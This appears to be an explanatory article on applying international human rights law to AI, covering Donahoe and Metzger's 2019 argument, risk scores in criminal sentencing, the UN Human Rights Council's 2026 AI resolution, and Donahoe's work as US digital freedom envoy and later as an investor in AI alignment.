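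Donahoe and Metzger took their standards for companies from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011, while Donahoe was ambassador. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims should have access to a remedy. A company shows this respect through due diligence, which means looking for ways its products might harm people's rights, acting on what it finds, checking whether the measures worked and reporting publicly. The principles are not a treaty, and a company does not break international law by ignoring them.

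### An algorithm in the courtroom

Criminal sentencing, which Donahoe and Metzger mentioned only briefly, is a good example of how their approach would work. Suppose a judge consults software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The private company that sells the software keeps its formula secret. The defendant gets a high score and a long sentence.

The right to equal treatment means the court should know whether the software makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The article cited a 2016 investigation of one such system in Florida by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

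Even an accurate score raises a separate problem of due process. Defendants have a right to a fair hearing, which normally includes a chance to challenge the evidence against them. They can do little to challenge a score if they cannot find out how the software weighed a past arrest or whether it recorded the arrest correctly. The judge may not be able to explain the score either.

The right to a remedy then requires a way to correct mistakes. A higher court could order a new sentencing hearing without the score, and the state could suspend the software while experts test it. The state cannot shift the blame to the software company, because a court imposed the sentence. Under the Guiding Principles, the company should have tested the software for bias before selling it and should help put right any harm it contributed to. A company's ethics code might recommend the same tests, but it would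 not give the defendant a right to a new hearing.

### Objections

American judges can disagree about what such rights require. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret risk score, provided they received written warnings about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence. Another court could reasonably decide that due process forbids secret evidence altogether. Governments disagree much more widely, as China showed in 2012 when it insisted on the "safe flow" of information.

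Donahoe and Metzger admitted that states interpret human rights in "vastly different ways" and that none fully complies. But they argued that even governments that abuse rights usually defend themselves in the language of rights, and that states breaking the rules risk international criticism. They also doubted that governments negotiating a new agreement on AI would promise as much as they already had. This is a good reason to keep the existing framework, since authoritarian governments would help write any new global agreement, but it does not make those governments apply the framework. A report on national AI strategies, mentioned in Donahoe's Freeman Spogli Institute profile, found that most governments paid only lip service to civil liberties.

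Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, yet companies build most AI systems. In their article, Donahoe and Metzger answered that governments have a duty to regulate companies and that the Guiding Principles set out what companies should do in the meantime. But where a government fails to act, the principles are as voluntary as the ethics codes they found inadequate. The principles do, however, apply to every company, not only to those that sign up, and legislators can turn them into law. The European Union did this in 2024, when it required some large companies to carry out due diligence, though it later narrowed the requirement.

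Broad rights also leave difficult technical choices open. The right to equal treatment, for example, does not specify which measures of a risk tool's performance a programmer should make equal across groups. Suppose 50 of every 100 defendants in one group reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in another. A tool identifies 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It treats the groups equally by those measures, but it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (40%) and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). The company behind the Florida software cited a similar kind of equality in its defence, arguing that a given score meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants. Researchers have since proved that when reoffending rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise all these measures at once.

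Donahoe and Metzger acknowledged that applying human rights to AI would take more work, and they suggested first steps. They wanted companies to disclose more about their algorithms and to practise "human rights by design", assessing a product's effects on rights during its development. They also wanted policymakers to learn about technology and technologists to learn about human rights. These measures would make the choice between kinds of fairness visible and require someone to justify it, but they would not determine which kind to choose. Here human rights law works better as a way to hold decision-makers accountable than as a technical standard.

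Donahoe and Metzger spent little time on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning. In 2019 they described it as technology that "does not yet exist and may never exist". By December 2026 AI systems were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Human rights law still requires governments and companies to prevent such systems from harming people, but it cannot provide engineers with methods for controlling them.

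### The Council's 2026 resolution on AI

On 6 October 2026 the Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI and human rights. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the law professor Yuval Shany traced it back through broader resolutions on digital technology in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025. In June the UN's human rights office had published a study of states' existing duties at each stage of an AI system's life, centred on due diligence, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026).

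The Council took much the same approach as Donahoe and Metzger. It affirmed that existing international law applies to AI from design to use, drew on the Guiding Principles and asked governments to consider human rights when they regulate AI. It also called for human oversight, transparency and effective remedies. These similarities don't show that their article influenced the text, since many lawyers and campaign groups had made similar arguments.

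The Council adopted the text without a vote, as it had the 2012 internet resolution. This is evidence that governments will accept, at least on paper, extending existing law to AI. But the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was no longer a member. Shany counted 13 co-sponsors from four of the UN's regions, while Donahoe had counted 85 for the 2012 resolution, though the two counts may come from different stages of the process.

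Campaigners' reactions suggest that the agreement was weakest where governments had the most to lose. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the attention to economic and social rights and to AI's environmental harms. They regretted that the Council had not adequately addressed AI surveillance or freedom of assembly and association, both of which Donahoe had worked on.

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wanted governments to go further. In September he had called on them to agree "red lines" for AI and set up independent checks on its safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Such limits could be consistent with Donahoe and Metzger's claim that AI needs no new moral principles, because a ban on a particular use can be based on an existing right. But governments would still have to negotiate each ban and decide who checks compliance.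 The Council will debate AI again in June 2027, and Türk's office is due to report by that autumn, according to La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026).

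## What did Donahoe do as digital freedom envoy, and what came after?

Donahoe returned to government on 5 September 2023 as the first Special Envoy and Coordinator for Digital Freedom, a presidential appointment in the State Department's new Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy. The department had told Congress in December 2021 that it intended to create the bureau (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Donahoe left on 13 December 2024, about five weeks before Joe Biden's term ended.

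### What an envoy can do

Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said Donahoe would work on online freedoms, digital inclusion and information integrity, according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB. Online freedoms include speaking, reading and organising on the internet without censorship or unlawful surveillance. Digital inclusion means helping people without internet access get online, and information integrity mostly means countering disinformation. These aims can conflict, because a government trying to suppress falsehoods may end up censoring its critics.

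A special envoy personally represents the president or the secretary of state on one country or issue. Biden appointed 47 of them, according to Ballotpedia's *Special envoys by administration*, for subjects ranging from the Arctic to food security. Envoys' influence varies widely. The United States Institute of Peace's *U.S. Special Envoys* (2011), based on interviews with envoys, reported staffs of one to 30 people. Some envoys only coordinated work inside the State Department, while others led the whole government's policy on their issue. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute, Nathaniel Fick, who headed the new bureau, called Donahoe the department's "chief advocate" on her three subjects. However, the announcements of her appointment mentioned no staff or budget.

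As envoy, Donahoe could speak for the United States abroad, negotiate with other governments and press American officials to take human rights seriously. She had no authority to regulate technology companies, give orders to other agencies or commit the country to a treaty on her own, and she no longer had the vote she had held in Geneva.

The department's existing Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor also worked on internet freedom. Supporters of special envoys argue that such envoys give a neglected issue a senior advocate. Critics reply that they duplicate the work of existing bureaus and make it unclear who is responsible for it. The overlap makes it hard to tell which of the department's results were Donahoe's.

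### Positions on AI, disinformation and authoritarian states

Few of Donahoe's speeches as envoy are easy to find. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, listed her as a speaker at a 2023 event on disinformation, but the listing does not include her remarks. When she took the job, she said there was "so much at stake when it comes to AI governance", digital inclusion and the protection of democracy, but she did not say what she would do about these priorities. Her earlier statements are more specific, though they were her own views and not government policy.

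While she was still running the Stanford incubator, a moderator asked Donahoe whether governments should ban AI, and she was undecided. According to GZERO Media's *Artificial intelligence and the importance of civics*, she understood why her colleague Larry Diamond wanted to stop the technology before it ruined democracy, but she also thought the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were sincere. She said society had done too little to counter AI-generated disinformation through culture and civic education. This fits her long-standing distrust of government control over content, but teaching people to recognise falsehoods takes years, and a fake recording can spread in the last days of an election campaign.

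She was firmer about China, and in articles for the Center for European Policy Analysis in 2020 and 2021, she urged the United States and the European Union to settle their disputes over technology policy and confront digital authoritarianism together. She wanted Europeans to resist "digital sovereignty", the idea that Europe should control more of its own technology and data. But one reason Europeans wanted this control was the American surveillance that Donahoe had criticised while at Human Rights Watch.

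By then she had also lost some of her earlier optimism. In 2012 she had taken China's acceptance of the internet resolution as a sign that its thinking was changing. But in Tech Policy Press' *Reversing the Tide on Tech Democracy*, she said that digital technology was "absolutely facilitating the spread of authoritarianism" and that the internet freedom movement, herself included, had been "incredibly naive" to expect it to liberate people.

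### Guidance for online platforms

On 11 March 2024 the United States and the European Union published ten recommendations for online platforms on protecting human rights defenders, people who peacefully promote human rights. Defenders include journalists, trade unionists, lawyers, land activists and staff of campaign groups. Their opponents may hack their phones, publish their home addresses or organise mass harassment, and online attacks sometimes lead to physical ones. At the launch of the more detailed American guidance on 29 March, a White House official described a reporter who was murdered at a car wash after being targeted with commercial spyware.

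The United States and the EU wanted platforms to adopt a policy for protecting human rights defenders, identify the risks defenders face, and exchange information with them and with other companies. *U.S.-EU Recommended Actions for Online Platforms on Protecting Human Rights Defenders Online* (2024), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also calls for platforms to set benchmarks for progress and provide enough staff. The American guidance added specific practices under each of the ten headings.

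The recommendations are not binding on companies. Robert Gilchrist, a senior official in the human rights bureau, asked companies to "adopt and adapt" them, according to CSIS's *Launch of the United States Guidance for Online Platforms* (2024). He based the request on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are also voluntary for companies. *Empty Promises*, an article on a University of Cincinnati law blog, criticised the lack of enforcement. Its opening example was Meta's suppression of more than 1,050 posts by Palestinians and their supporters after the Hamas attack of October 2023. This is a difficult case for voluntary guidance because the company that should protect the users is the one removing their posts.

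Binding rules would have their own risks, as Donahoe had noted about the German bill on illegal content. But a government could require a platform to answer urgent complaints, or to explain why it removed content, without telling it which opinions to allow.

Donahoe's part in the guidance is unclear. Officials began consulting defenders and campaign groups in January 2023, eight months before her appointment, according to Nextgov's *US, EU recommend protections for human rights defenders online* (2024). Gilchrist, who presented the guidance for the State Department, worked in a different bureau. Donahoe may have contributed in the last months of drafting, but the timing makes it unlikely that she started the project.

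### The AI and human rights profile

The department's main AI document in this period was closer to Donahoe's own work. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the department to write guidance on human rights risks. On 25 July 2024, her bureau published that guidance as the U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). It is for governments, companies and civil society groups that build, buy or use AI anywhere in the world.

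The department based AI governance on human rights for much the same reasons Donahoe and Metzger gave in 2019. It also linked problems with AI to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but used a narrower set of examples: discrimination, privacy, free expression, and assembly and association.

Donahoe probably had some involvement in the profile, since it carries her bureau's name, but this resemblance does not show that she wrote or shaped it. Its main text names no individual authors, and by 2024 many human rights lawyers used the same reasoning.

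The profile was of practical use because it put human rights into a procedure that engineers and managers already knew. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards, had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The framework groups this work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The department showed where human rights checks fit into each function.

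Suppose a city welfare office wants software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. Following the profile, it would work roughly like this:

- **Govern:** The office publishes a policy on AI and human rights, trains its staff, checks the risks of buying from an outside vendor and plans how to shut the system down if it causes unacceptable harm.
- **Map:** It defines what the software is for and consults claimants. It also compares the software with less risky alternatives, including ones that do not use AI.
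- **Measure:** People who did not develop the software test it for errors, including whether it wrongly flags some groups more often than others.
- **Manage:** The office deals with the most serious risks first, tells claimants when errors may have affected them and gives them a way to seek redress.

The comparison with alternatives is probably the most demanding step. An organisation that takes it seriously has to consider not using AI at all, whereas many ethics codes are written on the assumption that it will. But the department described the whole profile as "non-binding", so there is no penalty under it for skipping steps. Organisations that follow them still decide for themselves which remaining risks are "undue".

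Before the State Department published the profile, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that the department might neglect AI's benefits (*State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights*). The final text partly met this concern by including instructions for organisations to weigh benefits as well as harms, and it listed detecting forced labour as a possible use. In a letter mainly about AI in armed conflict, Democratic senators Welch and Durbin welcomed the profile as "a critical first step" (*Letter from Senators Welch and Durbin on the Use of AI*, 2024). Wells complained that the profile read as if the United States did not want to lead on AI and human rights (*A Critical Look at the State Department's Risk Management Profile*, 2024).

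### The Freedom Online Coalition and a binding treaty

The United States chaired the Freedom Online Coalition in 2023, and Donahoe became envoy that year, when most of the American term was over. Wendy Sherman, then deputy secretary of state, had set out the American priorities in March, according to DFRLab's *Wendy Sherman on the United States’ priorities as it takes the helm* (2023). Donahoe knew the coalition well from serving in its advisory network and on its cybersecurity working group.

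The Netherlands became chair of the Freedom Online Coalition in 2024 and held a meeting of ministers in New York on 23 September about applying human rights standards to AI. According to the coalition's *FOC UNGA 79 Ministerial Side-Event* (2024), the Dutch foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, argued that protecting human rights does not hold back economic growth. Blinken gave the last speech. The event fell within Donahoe's mandate, but her role in it is not clear. The coalition issued a joint statement on AI and human rights in 2025, after she had left. Such statements are political commitments that courts cannot enforce.

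The department did sign one agreement designed to be binding. On 5 September 2024 it announced that Richard Verma, a deputy secretary of state, had travelled to Vilnius to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The U.S. Department of State (2024) called it the first international treaty to set shared standards for how governments use AI while respecting rights. A country normally has to ratify a treaty before its obligations apply, so the American signature did not by itself create enforceable rules. The announcement did not establish that Donahoe played any part in the signing or the treaty.

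### What happened after January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. This removed the instruction that had led to the human rights profile but did not automatically cancel the profile. By September 2025 the text was in the State Department's archive of Biden-era web pages. New administrations routinely archive their predecessors' pages, so the move doesn't prove that the department repudiated the profile. Organisations can still use it, but American diplomats have little to promote in an archived document.

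As of 20 January 2026, a year into Trump's second term, Ballotpedia listed ten special envoys he had named that term, but no successor to Donahoe as digital freedom envoy. The department may have abolished the post or left it empty.

The new administration also reversed policy on information integrity, one of her three subjects. In April 2025 Marco Rubio, Blinken's successor, closed the State Department office that countered foreign disinformation, accusing it and its predecessor of helping to censor Americans. In July the administration's AI action plan called for removing references to misinformation from the NIST framework that the profile relied on.

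The platform recommendations depend less on the US government because the EU published them too. Because they are voluntary, companies can keep following them whatever the State Department does, but can also drop them without breaking any law.

### Stanford, board work and AI investments

Donahoe is now an affiliated scholar at the Global Digital Policy Incubator, the Stanford programme she used to direct. According to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, her research priorities include international trends in AI governance, authoritarian uses of digital technology, and technical methods for aligning AI with democratic norms. She is also interested in tools that use AI or blockchain to support democracy.

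She is vice chair of the National Endowment for Democracy, a private nonprofit, funded mostly by Congress, that supports democracy groups abroad. She is also a trustee of Dartmouth College and of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institute. An OECD biography from her time as envoy lists her as a former member of all three boards, so she appears to have stepped down while in government and returned afterwards.

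Her newest role is managing partner of Sympatico Ventures, according to Tech Policy Press. The World Economic Forum says her work and investments centre on AI alignment research, AI assurance technologies and new approaches to governance.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave according to human values and intentions. For example, a developer might reward a model during training for respecting privacy, so that it does so even in situations the developer did not foresee. AI assurance produces evidence that a system is safe and does what its developer claims, through methods such as testing, outside audits, certification and monitoring after release. A hospital buying a diagnostic system needs this evidence because it cannot rely on the seller's word, even if the seller means well.

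Researchers have begun to connect alignment with the human rights standards that Donahoe has long promoted. *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (2026), by Google employees Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, describes an experiment with 100 simulated failures by AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks. Two language models judged each failure, once using categories based on the Universal Declaration and once using a list of safety rules drawn from government and company policies.

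In one case, an agent helping with a patent application missed an earlier description of a surgical suture and wrongly concluded that the design was patentable. Under the ordinary safety rules, the judges recommended disclaimers and a patent lawyer. Under the human rights categories, they also considered whether a patent might keep poorer patients from getting the suture, and suggested other forms of licensing. The experiment compared feedback on failures but did not train an agent on that feedback to see whether its behavior improved. The researchers acknowledged that human rights can conflict and that legal cultures resolve those conflicts differently. Donahoe did not take part in the experiment, but it may link the legal principles in her 2019 article to the technical work she now says she supports.

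Her recent views are harder to establish because few articles or talks by her from 2025 and 2026 are easy to find, although Tech Policy Press lists her as a contributor. Her biographies show which subjects interest her, but not which AI laws she favours or how strictly she thinks governments should control the most capable systems.

Donahoe both invests in AI and comments on its governance. A law requiring outside audits, for example, could bring customers to companies that sell assurance tools, though she may not have invested in any. Many investors also work on policy, and the overlap is not evidence of misconduct. Her public biographies say that she invests but do not name the companies, so readers cannot tell which proposals might affect her financially.
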